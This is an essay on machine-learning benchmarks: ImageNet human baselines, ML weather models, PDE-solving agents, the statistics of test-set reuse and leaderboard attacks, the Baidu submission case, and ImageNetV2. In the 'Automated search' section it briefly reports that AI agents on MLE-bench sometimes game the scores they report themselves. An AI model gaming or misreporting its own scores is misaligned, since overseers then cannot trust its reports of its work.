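To compare people with the models, ImageNet's organisers built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of all 1,000 classes, each with 13 example photographs, and asked people to pick five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that some of the classes existed, so the organisers relied on two people who had practised. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, though a difficult dog or bird could take several. This person's top-5 error was 5.1 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0 percent against GoogLeNet's 5.8. Almost half of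 the second person's mistakes came from not noticing that the right class was on the list.

The organisers compared the first person with GoogLeNet using a test for separate samples, which gave a one-sided probability of 2.2 percent. Both had labelled the same images, so McNemar's test suits the data better. The published figures imply that the person alone was right on 72 images and GoogLeNet alone on 46. The statistic is 26²/118 = 5.7, and a value that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so the person's lead was probably real. GoogLeNet alone was right on 24 images and the second person alone on 8, which gives a statistic of 8.0, so GoogLeNet's lead over the second person was probably real too.

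In 2014 the best network beat one practised person and lost to another. The better person's error rate of 5.1 percent, measured on 1,500 images, has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, and a third person might have scored quite differently. The two people also made different mistakes. On the 204 images that both had labelled, they were both wrong on 2.4 percent, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9 percent.

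AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds a lower reference point from five untrained people, the researchers and a few friends, who tried the same task with no time limit. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74 to 89 percent, with a median of 81. AlexNet was the first entry to beat that median, in 2012, and in 2015 a single 152-layer network beat the practised person's 5.1 percent error with 4.5 percent on the validation images. AI Impacts therefore estimates that it took three years to go from untrained to trained human level. The dates are reasonable, but both human levels were measured on very few people. The task was also to match the label that ImageNet gave to a photograph, and much of what the practised person had learned was the list of classes.

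### Top-1 accuracy in 2026

*MAPS* (2026) lists top-1 accuracy on the validation images for 20 widely used, publicly available models trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A version of AlexNet scores 56.5 percent. ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the 2015 winner, scores 76.1 percent, and ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional design from 2022, scores 84.1 percent.

The best recent results from the same training images are a little higher. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 percent for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. It cites previous bests of 85.4 percent for transformers and 85.5 percent for convolutional networks. The half-point gain over convolutional networks amounts to 250 of the 50,000 images, so progress with these training images has become slow.

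Models that learn from other data first do better. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a network that was trained on very large outside collections and then frozen. Fitting only a simple linear classifier to ImageNet's labelled images, a procedure called linear probing, gave 89.3 percent. This is more than three points above 86.0, a large gap at this level, though the models also differ in design and training. The score may be close to the limit of what the benchmark can measure. If Volkov and colleagues are right that about 12 percent of the validation labels are wrong, a program that always recognised the main object correctly would score only about 88.

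### Weather models, 2020 to 2026

*WeatherBench 2*, by Rasp and colleagues, reviews the studies that used the first WeatherBench in 2020 and 2021. One group applied a U-Net on a 2-degree grid, another used a deeper network to forecast up to five days ahead in a single step on the benchmark's 5.6-degree grid, and a third made probabilistic forecasts. None came close to matching the physical models.

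Machine-learning weather forecasts improved in early 2022, when Ryan Keisler trained a graph neural network, which passes information between linked points on the globe. On a 1-degree grid, its errors in the upper atmosphere were comparable to those of some operational physical models. Pangu-Weather then used a quarter-degree grid and had lower errors than the European centre's HRES forecast. GraphCast, which scaled up Keisler's approach, soon outperformed HRES on many measures too. FengWu and FuXi achieved good scores on longer forecasts, and NeuralGCM combined a physical core with learned parts.

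These models trained on ERA5 at or near its full resolution instead of using the coarse files that WeatherBench had prepared. A quarter-degree grid has about a million points per layer, about 500 times the 2,048 points on which the first WeatherBench scored forecasts. The test years also differed. Keisler tested on 2012, 2016 and 2020, and the Pangu-Weather team on 2018, 2020 and 2021, while WeatherBench had reserved 2017 and 2018 for testing. Comparing the models fairly required WeatherBench 2, which appeared after most of them.

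The newer teams also tackled the compounding errors that had ruined the forecasts of the first WeatherBench's step-by-step network. Keisler and the GraphCast team trained their models on chains of up to twelve six-hour steps, penalising errors that built up over up to three days. The Pangu-Weather team reduced the number of steps by combining four models, trained for jumps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A 31-hour forecast then takes three steps, of 24, 6 and 1 hours, instead of 31 hourly ones.

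The new models also needed far less computing power. A 15-day forecast with the IFS on a 9 km grid takes about 50 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each. Pangu-Weather needs a few seconds on one graphics processor, and GraphCast about a minute on one of Google's chips.

The comparison with HRES favours models trained to minimise squared error, because they learn to predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, which lowers their RMSE, while HRES predicts a single course of the weather. Averaging the 50 members of the IFS ensemble has the same effect. According to Rasp and colleagues, the single-forecast models beat that average only for the first three to six days, after which the physical ensemble had the lowest error. This was still a remarkable result for models that had trailed badly three years earlier, but their lead was narrower than the comparison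 with HRES suggests.

Newer machine-learning systems produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them directly with conventional ensemble forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that forecasting services now run. GenCast starts each forecast from random noise and gradually refines it into a plausible weather map. WeatherNext 2 is trained directly on CRPS. Wessel and colleagues started both systems and the IFS ensemble from the European centre's operational analysis and scored all three on land temperature in 2022.

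Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25 percent lower than the IFS ensemble, and GenCast's was 17 percent lower. Both led at every forecast length up to five days. But weather services usually correct ensemble output statistically for known errors before publishing it, and a standard correction alone lowered the IFS score by 14 percent. By these figures, WeatherNext 2's score was roughly 13 percent lower than the corrected IFS score, and GenCast's was 3 or 4 percent lower.

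The machine-learning systems are now clearly ahead on this test, though the margin depends a good deal on which version of the IFS is the baseline. The test covers one quantity in one year. In 2022 the IFS ensemble ran on a grid of about 18 km, and the centre moved it to 9 km in 2023, so the lead over today's version could be smaller. Both systems also start from the operational analysis, which a physical model produces. Other tests are needed to judge how well they handle day-to-day forecasting and rare or extreme weather.

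### PDEBench and agents that design solvers

PDEBench has no similar record because its 35 datasets and eight metrics don't produce a single winning score to plot. Researchers have also used it in two different ways.

One use of PDEBench is as a test. Most of its equations are simulated with several coefficient values, and a network given only the state of a fluid can't always determine which value applies. In 2023 Takamoto and two other makers of PDEBench published a method that gives the network the coefficients as an extra input. The other use is as training material. Physics foundation models are trained on simulations of many different equations at once and then adapted to a new one with little extra data. The groups of Michael McCabe and Zhongkai Hao both included PDEBench simulations in the training data for early foundation models. In this role the benchmark is more like ImageNet's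 training images, a supply of data that would be hard to produce again.

By 2026 researchers were also using language models to do the design work. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes two approaches. In ADSL-PDE, the language model chooses among a fixed set of design options and a program turns the choices into code, so fewer designs fail to run. In AgenticSciML, which is more open-ended, several agents look up methods, propose network designs and training procedures, criticise each other's proposals, and write the code.

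Li, Wang and Sun (2026) built *AutoPDEBench*, a benchmark for such agents that is separate from PDEBench despite its name. It has 25 datasets, 18 of them new and seven from public sources. Each has some difficult feature: shock waves, particles instead of a grid, missing observations, or forecasts of 5,000 steps. They chose new problems partly because a language model may have memorised solutions to the standard ones, which are widely covered in papers and code online.

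In Li and colleagues' agent, a planner reads the description of the data and the results so far, then proposes a network, a training objective and settings. A coder turns the plan into a program, and a debugger repairs it if it fails. After each of five rounds, the agent is given only its validation error. Li and colleagues then take the design with the lowest validation error and score it on test data that the agent has never seen. PDEBench's own baselines did not separate validation data from test data in this way.

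The agent's designs had a lower RMSE than all five general-purpose networks on 20 of the 25 datasets, although on one of these 20 none of the five could run. With partly hidden starting conditions, the agent's error was 0.086 and the best general-purpose network's was 1.98, but on data of mixed resolution the errors were 3.46 and 3.48. The agent's error was almost three times that of the best network for a solid sphere falling into water, and six times as large on the 5,000-step forecasts.

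A general-purpose network is fairly easy to beat with a design that an agent has made for one dataset, so Li and colleagues also compared the agent's designs with specialised networks by human researchers on three of the datasets. The agent's designs beat those too. This comparison covers only three datasets, but it is more informative because both sides had tailored their networks to the problem.

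The results vary from run to run. On the dataset with mixed equation settings, the agent's design had an error of 1.35 after five rounds in the main experiment, but the fifth design in a separate, longer run had an error of 0.91. A comparison of 11 language models for running the agent used the same dataset. GPT-5.5 came first with an error of 1.35, and the next two models had 1.87. That gap is not much larger than the difference between the two runs, so the order of the top models is uncertain. GPT-4o, a much older model, was clearly worse, at 4.06.

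No family of human-designed networks dominates. Of the 24 datasets that at least one of the five general-purpose networks could handle, one of the three transformers had the lowest error among the five on 15, a graph-based network on five, and a network that works on a compressed state on four. No single network had the lowest error on more than seven. Li and colleagues left out PDEBench's original baselines, the FNO and the U-Net, because such methods need a regular grid. PDEBench's data come on regular grids, so these results don't show which family would lead there today.

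### Did the benchmarks cause the progress?

Falling errors on ImageNet don't show how much the benchmark contributed, because there is no control group. Measuring that would require a second field of image recognition with the same researchers, chips and photographs but no competition. The available evidence comes from partial substitutes for that comparison.

One argument for benchmarks comes from speech recognition research before they existed. Schmidt quotes John Pierce of Bell Labs, who wrote of the field in 1969: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Pierce meant that people built elaborate systems that did little and taught nobody anything definite. After his criticisms, the US government stopped funding speech recognition and machine translation for 10 to 20 years, until DARPA introduced its common tests.

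David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, argues that rapid progress comes from "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun, and compete on a common task. A researcher can then quickly download and run the best current method, change one part, see whether the score improves, and publish the result for others to build on. The argument requires only that the ranking of methods be reliable, because a field that keeps building on the top method will then improve. Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are mainly good for ranking methods.

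Convolutional networks were an old idea that many vision researchers still distrusted in 2012, when AlexNet, one such network, beat its nearest rival by almost ten points. Schmidt's slides describe an immediate controversy over the result. But everyone had accepted the hidden test set in advance, and most competitors were using convolutional networks the next year. A paper with its own private test would probably not have changed so many minds so quickly.

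Schmidt describes a run of papers on recommender systems, which predict what films or products a person will like, that reported new records with neural networks, although well-known older methods did better when run properly. Schmidt blames the difficulty of running baselines well, small differences in the task from paper to paper, and weak incentives to make a baseline look good. A standard, competitive benchmark removes much of the problem, and Schmidt thinks researchers are unlikely to overlook a strong baseline on ImageNet. This is some evidence that the competition itself matters, though the two fields differ in other ways.

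Schmidt also asks whether other methods could have solved ImageNet if they had received the same attention. Two groups spent years trying. The best kernel method, which classifies images by their similarity to training examples, reached 90 percent on CIFAR-10 by about 2020, one point above AlexNet's result from 2012, and took roughly 100 times as much computation as a convolutional network. A method based on wavelets, which describe images at several scales, had passed AlexNet on ImageNet by six points, but convolutional networks had gained 32 points in the meantime. This suggests that convolutional networks were better and did not merely attract more people, but the comparison is very unequal because most of the field worked on them and only a few researchers worked on the alternatives.

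Faster chips are the most obvious alternative explanation for the higher scores. AlexNet depended on graphics processors, and the 2015 winner would have been impractical on the machines of 2010. The Pangu-Weather team trained on 192 graphics processors for 16 days. But Keisler came close to some operational forecasts after five and a half days on a single processor, so by 2022 the amount of hardware was not the main obstacle. A better chip also helps every method that can use it, so researchers can't learn from the chip alone which design to run.

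More training data may also explain some of the gains, and the ImageNet organisers made something close to a controlled comparison of its effect. In the competition's object-detection task, a program must find every object in an image. The organisers enlarged the training set for this task between 2013 and 2014. The University of Amsterdam team scored 22.6 out of 100 in 2013. The same system scored 26.3 when trained on the larger set, and the team's improved 2014 system, trained on the same data, scored 32.0. The extra data therefore accounted for about four points of the gain and the new method for about six. In classification, AlexNet's error fell from 16.4 to 15.3 percent when its developers added extra training images, a small change compared with its lead over the runner-up.

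ImageNet's training images were also useful outside the competition. Vision researchers began to train networks on ImageNet first and then adapt them to tasks with fewer labelled examples. Google's winning detection entry of 2014 used the classification images as extra training data. Part of ImageNet's influence on computer vision therefore came from its very large collection of labelled images, which would have been useful even without the competition.

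For weather forecasting, the evidence that the benchmark caused the leap is weaker. Several groups had already tried neural networks before WeatherBench, and their efforts led to its creation. The models that made the leap trained on ERA5, which the European centre had built for meteorologists. Weather services had also long scored their models with agreed formulas, which both versions of WeatherBench borrowed from. The first WeatherBench probably helped by showing machine-learning researchers what to predict and how far behind they were. I expect the public release of ERA5 mattered more, since the leading models could have trained without WeatherBench's files but not without ERA5.

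AutoPDEBench offers a small test of one part of the argument, the effect of repeated scoring, because the data and the hardware limit stay fixed while the agent revises its design. Li and colleagues ran the agent for 30 rounds on three datasets. On the one with mixed equation settings, the thirtieth design's test error was 69 percent lower than the first's, and most of the improvement came after the tenth round, when the agent found better architectures. On high-speed flow, the error fell by 14 percent. On the third dataset, in which particles enter and leave the flow, it rose by 6 percent, as the agent mostly made small adjustments to settings. Feedback from the scores helped mainly when the agent used it to look for a different kind of design rather than to tune the one it had.

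## What statistical theory says about reusing a test set

Researchers have scored thousands of models on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Some of those models may have high scores only because they happen to suit these particular images. In statistical theory, the upper limit on this effect is about one percentage point if researchers choose their models without looking at earlier scores, and far higher if they use those scores to choose what to submit next.

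### Models chosen in advance

Take one finished model that nobody has adjusted to the test data. Its true accuracy is its accuracy on all images from the same source, and its test accuracy is an estimate from n of them. An inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits how often the two differ by more than some amount ε:

chance of a difference larger than ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε²n)

With 50,000 images and ε = 0.01, or one percentage point, the chance is at most 1 in 11,000.

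With k models there are k chances for a misleading score. The chance that at least one model strays by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5 percent and solving for ε gives the largest error to expect, with 95 percent confidence, among all k models:

ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

For 50,000 images, the error is at most 0.6 percentage points for one model, 1.0 for a thousand and 1.3 for a million. This limit grows slowly because the number of models, k, appears only inside a logarithm.

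These figures are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for models of any accuracy. By this formula, about 550 models can share the ImageNet images if every score is to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated the exact number for models with a true accuracy of 75.6 percent and got 257,397.

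The formula assumes independent test items, each scored between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly to weather forecasts or simulations. It still shows how much the number of items matters. WeatherBench 2's test year has 732 forecasts, and with that many independent items, the error for a single model could reach 5 points. PDEBench's three-dimensional gas simulations have ten test samples, and with ten independent items, the error could reach 43 points.

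### Models chosen after seeing earlier scores

The sum over k models is valid only if the k models would have been the same whatever the test scores turned out to be. In practice a researcher sees a score and then decides what to try next. A test set of 50,000 images can return 50,001 different scores, and each could lead to a different second model. Each of those could lead to 50,001 different third models, and so on. After k rounds there are up to 50,001^(k−1) models that the researcher might have ended up testing. The formula holds again if it counts all of them, but the result is much worse:

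| Models scored on 50,000 images | Largest error if chosen in advance | Largest error if each choice may depend on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 33 points |

The right-hand column gives upper bounds on the errors, so actual errors could be much smaller. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows they can be large. In a slightly stronger variant, a test consists of 10,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers, and a participant who hasn't read the questions can submit lists of answers and see their scores.

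1. The participant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. They score about 50 percent, with a typical deviation of half a point caused by luck.
2. The participant reverses every answer on each list that scored below half, so a list with 49.6 percent becomes one with 50.4. The lists now average 50.4 percent.
3. For each question, the participant takes the answer that most of the lists give, and submits the result.

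On a typical question, about 504 of the 1,000 lists now have the right answer. That is only 4 more than an even split, and the count typically varies by about 16 from question to question, so the majority is right on about 60 percent of the questions. The final list therefore scores about 60 percent, although its author knows nothing about the subject and would get 50 percent on new questions. If the author had fixed all the lists in advance, every score would have been within about 2.3 points of the truth.

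The gain is roughly 0.32 × √(k/n). Each list's advantage is proportional to 1/√n, and these advantages add up over k lists, while the random variation in the vote grows only as √k. Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore roughly doubles the gain. Blum and Hardt's version keeps only the lists that scored at least half, so it needs about twice as many submissions for the same gain.

Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier scores. Honest researchers often train many models, pick those with the best scores and combine their predictions by voting. If they pick by test score, they are carrying out a mild form of the attack.

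### Hidden labels, submission limits and the Ladder

Hiding the test labels, as ImageNet's organisers did, stops people from copying the answers but doesn't prevent the attack, which needs only scores. Competition organisers therefore add other restrictions. Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning competitions, splits the hidden data in two, using one part for the public leaderboard during the competition and the other for the final ranking. It also limits how often people can submit. At ImageNet's limit of two submissions a week, submitting 1,000 random lists would take almost ten years.

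Rounding the scores gives little protection, because the attack still works if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is one point for 10,000 questions. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, far more precision than the attack needs. Adding random noise to the scores works better. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), suitable noise reduces the worst-case error from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n. For k = 1,000 submissions and n = 10,000 questions, this lowers the worst-case error from 32 points to 6, ignoring constant factors.

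Blum and Hardt's own defence is an algorithm called the Ladder. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It also rounds new scores to a multiple of the margin. If the margin is one point and the previous best is 80 percent, the Ladder reports 80 for a submission that scores 80.6 and 81 for one that scores 81.3.

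The participant therefore learns almost nothing from most submissions to the Ladder. With a one-point margin, the reported score can improve only about a hundred times, however many submissions there are, so the number of models the participant might test is far below 50,001^(k−1). With 50,000 test items and a margin of three points, Blum and Hardt's formula limits the error to about 9.5 points after a thousand submissions and 11 after a million. This limit holds against any strategy and grows slowly with the number of submissions, but it is too loose to rank ImageNet models that are half a point apart. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found a randomised version whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test items.

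In simulations, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. When Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard based on 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's scoring method gave strongly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance for lists fixed in advance. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so a stream of random lists sets few records.

With a fixed margin, real improvements smaller than the margin go unreported. Blum and Hardt therefore also give a version that compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and uses the standard error of the gap between them as the margin. For the two classifiers compared on 1,000 images at the start, the margin would be 0.9 or 1.3 points, depending on how often the classifiers disagree, and the Ladder would report the two-point lead in both cases. Blum and Hardt ran this version on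 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking of the top ten barely changed.

If the Ladder keeps one record per account, it also depends on each participant having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy, so a participant with 30 accounts would require a test set 30 times as large.

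### Baidu's submissions to ImageNet

The Baidu team that exceeded ImageNet's submission limit had at least 30 accounts. The leading systems differed little in 2015. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.58 percent for Baidu's system, 4.82 for Google's and 4.94 for Microsoft's.

After an inquiry, Baidu concluded that a team leader, Ren Wu, had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him. Wu denied cheating, in an email quoted in *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (AIwire, 2015). The rule on the upload page was "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and Wu read "you" as each individual. On that reading, the five authors could have submitted about 260 times, and the team submitted about 200 times. Wu conceded that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week. His reading of the rule doesn't explain why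 the five authors used 30 accounts.

Picking the luckiest of 200 submissions could account for part of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google, but probably not all of it. An error near 4.6 percent on 100,000 images has a standard error of 0.07 points, so if the submissions were equally good and their scores independent, the best would be about 0.18 points better than average. Variants of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so their scores vary less. If two variants typically disagreed on 1 percent of the images, the gain would be only about 0.06 points. These estimates leave out the benefit of using test scores to decide what to develop next, which is harder to quantify.

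### Why reuse may do little harm

The worst-case figures describe somebody who is trying to exploit the test set. Several features of ordinary research make the damage smaller.

Having more possible answers makes a test score harder to inflate. In a yes/no test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it rules out only one possibility. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their proof assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the images, so they also tried attacks that started from the predictions of a model with about 75 percent accuracy. The most effective attack focused on the few classes that the model ranked highest for each image, and it inflated the score by about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. The same number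 of random lists of answers would gain about 10 points on 50,000 yes/no questions. Three points would still be a large lead on today's leaderboard, but nobody is likely to carry out such an attack by accident.

Models also resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. The average was 85 percent, against 62 percent if the models had made their mistakes independently. Chance raises or lowers the scores of similar models together, so testing a hundred of them gives far fewer than a hundred separate chances of a misleading score. After accounting for this similarity, they calculated that about four times as many models, or roughly a million, could share the test set with errors below one point. That calculation applies to models chosen in advance. For models chosen in response to scores, Mania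 and colleagues could prove a benefit only if the researcher's possible choices fall into a limited number of similar groups.

Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. Researchers who check only whether a new method clearly beats the record, and ignore smaller differences, are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. *Datasets* points out that publication encourages this, since a paper usually needs a significant improvement over earlier models. But researchers also see which classes or tasks a model does badly on. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyzes a leaderboard that has several criteria and must accurately report the best score under every weighting of them. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria is about as large as that logarithm, the test set must grow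 with the square root of the number of submissions, which is far faster. WeatherBench 2 has eight headline quantities and PDEBench has eight metrics on 35 datasets, so both give more feedback than ImageNet's single accuracy figure. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show whether eight criteria are already too many.

Most users of a benchmark care more about the ranking of the models than about their accuracy. If repeated use inflates all the scores by a similar amount, the ranking doesn't change. Models did keep largely the same order when researchers tested them on newly collected ImageNet-style photographs. But the ranking can be wrong when some teams tune on the test data and others don't. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that such tuning is common, and that no earlier study had isolated its effect on the comparison when every method is tuned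 this way.

### Evidence from 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's test sets have a public and a private part, which can be used to measure how much reuse inflates scores in practice. The two parts normally come from one random split, so overfitting to the public part should make public scores higher than private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

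Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private scores was under two points and was as often negative as positive, as chance would produce. The five competitions with larger gaps all had a problem with the data. In one, the organisers had not divided the test set at random. Another had about 4,000 test items that came from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with at most 209 items. They suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

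Overfitting should be worst among the best submissions, so the analysis also covered the top 10 percent. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, one of which received 35,247, the largest inflation was about one percentage point, in a competition where accuracies were around 55 percent. Many of the gaps for the top submissions were larger than chance alone would explain, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

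This study is the best direct evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm, because the random split rules out distribution shift as an explanation. The result may not carry over fully to ImageNet. Kaggle participants know that the private part of the test set will decide the prize, which gives them a reason to distrust small gains on the public leaderboard that ImageNet researchers reporting validation accuracy don't have. The study also covers only classification, so it is weak evidence about benchmarks like WeatherBench and PDEBench that score numerical predictions.

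### Automated search

Programs that choose settings automatically, and AI agents that design whole models, can try many more versions than a person can. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined large collections of automated searches, and its results were consistent with the theory that many classes make overfitting harder. Mania and colleagues found that automated search produces very similar models. Twenty designs drawn at random from one search on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5 percent of outcomes, compared with about 94 percent for independent models of the same accuracy.

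Agents overfit the data they use to choose between versions. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses agents on MLE-bench, a set of tasks from past Kaggle competitions in which an agent can win medals. The agents choose their final entry by its validation score. In earlier experiments, choosing it by test score instead raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* gives two reasons. Agents sometimes game the scores they report themselves, and they use the same validation data both to guide the search and to pick the final entry. The gap probably overstates the harm, because an entry chosen by test score also benefits from luck on the test data.

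*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) builds on an idea that Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021. They imagine a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set, and ask how long a description of the model this referee would need. A short description can't carry much information about the test images. There are 2^B possible descriptions of B bits, so the formula for models chosen in advance limits how far measured accuracy can be from true accuracy. With 50,000 images, the difference is at most 2.7 points for a model that can be described in 100 bits and 8.3 points for one that needs 1,000 bits.

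Another approach is to give less feedback to an agent that rewrites itself. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, a method that tells the agent only whether the evaluator accepted its latest change. REUSE divides the permitted chance of error among all possible sequences of acceptances and rejections. The analysis of the Ladder uses the same kind of counting.

All these guarantees require an assumption about how the next model depends on earlier scores. The designer of an automated agent can fix how it uses those scores and record every one it sees. Nobody has such a record for ImageNet. Researchers publish only some of their runs and rarely note which score led to which decision, so even the number of models tested is unknown. In theory, the error could be anywhere from about a point to large enough to make the scores meaningless, and only testing on new photographs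 can show where ImageNet falls in that range.

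## New test images and new labels for ImageNet

Researchers have checked ImageNet's scores by collecting new photographs and by relabelling the old ones. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the old ones. In the latest relabelling, a third of the old photographs had more than one valid label. Neither check changed the models' ranking much.

### ImageNetV2

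Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar published a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, in 2019. They imitated the original validation set because most papers reported models that had been developed and scored on it.

They collected photographs from Flickr, which had also supplied ImageNet's images, and used only uploads from about the same period. Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked them in much the same way as for ImageNet, by viewing sets of 48 and picking the photographs that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. Every set included some original validation images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for those too.

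To make the new images about as easy to recognise as the old ones, the team matched the selection frequencies of the two sets within each class. For example, if 40 percent of the old goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range. They then removed incorrect images by hand. The finished set has 10,000 images, ten per class.

The team ran more than 60 models on the new images, and every one lost accuracy. These are the top-1 results for eight of them:

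| Model | Validation images | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 | 23 to 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30 to 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |
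| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 to 65 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent. The winner of the 2013 competition had 89 percent, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

- The adaptivity gap is the accuracy on the old test images minus the accuracy on all images from the old source. Test-set overfitting makes it positive.
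- The distribution gap is the accuracy on all images from the old source minus the accuracy on all images from the new one. It is positive if the new procedure produces harder images.
- The sampling gap comes from the luck of drawing these particular 10,000 images.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is at most about one point either way at 95 percent confidence. Nobody can measure the adaptivity and distribution gaps separately for a single model, since that would require its accuracy on every image from the old source. But if overfitting contributed to the drop, later models should lose more accuracy on new images, because they come from more rounds of tuning on the same test images.

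The results show no such pattern. A straight line describes the relation between the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope has a 95 percent range of 1.07 to 1.19, so each extra point of accuracy on the validation images went with slightly more than one extra point on ImageNetV2. The best model led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the validation images and by 28.2 points on ImageNetV2.

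Part of that growth comes from how accuracy changes with difficulty. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every classifier has a skill and every image a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. If all the new images were harder by the same amount, chosen to fit the best model and AlexNet as closely as possible, the two classifiers would score about 73 and 43 percent. The lead would grow to 30 points because extra difficulty lowers accuracy more near 50 percent than near 80. A harder test should therefore produce a slope above 1. The observed lead is a little under 30 points, which could reflect a point or two of overfitting by the later models.

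The pattern also can't reveal overfitting that affects all models equally. If years of reuse had inflated every score by three points, the order and the slope would be the same.

### Why the scores fell

The explanation that Recht and colleagues prefer is that the new images are slightly harder. They built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that more workers had picked:

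| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images (the standard ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Every image at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, and each has a higher average frequency than the 0.71 the team measured for the old validation images. Yet the average score varies by 14 points among them. That is as large as the range across the convolutional networks the team tested, excluding AlexNet and a few small networks designed to match it. Choosing which correctly labelled photographs to keep can therefore change an accuracy figure as much as several years of research.

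The matched set should not have been harder, since its images had the same selection frequencies as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in those frequencies. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of workers who would pick an image. Most of the old images were easy to recognise because they had already passed ImageNet's filter, while the new candidates came straight from a search and included many poor matches. Eight votes out of ten are therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a new candidate than for an old image.

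The same thing happens if someone flips each of a pile of fair coins ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. The kept coins match a two-headed coin perfectly on those ten flips, but they will land heads about half the time on the next ten.

Engstrom and colleagues also worked out a simplified case. With their illustrative values and ten workers per image, about 71 percent of the new set would resemble the old images, and 29 percent would resemble the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share resembling the unfiltered pool would fall to 9 percent.

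They then collected fresh votes from 40 workers per image. The old images had an average frequency of 85.2 percent and the new ones 80.7 percent, so the new images were harder to recognise. The 2019 votes show the same effect. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

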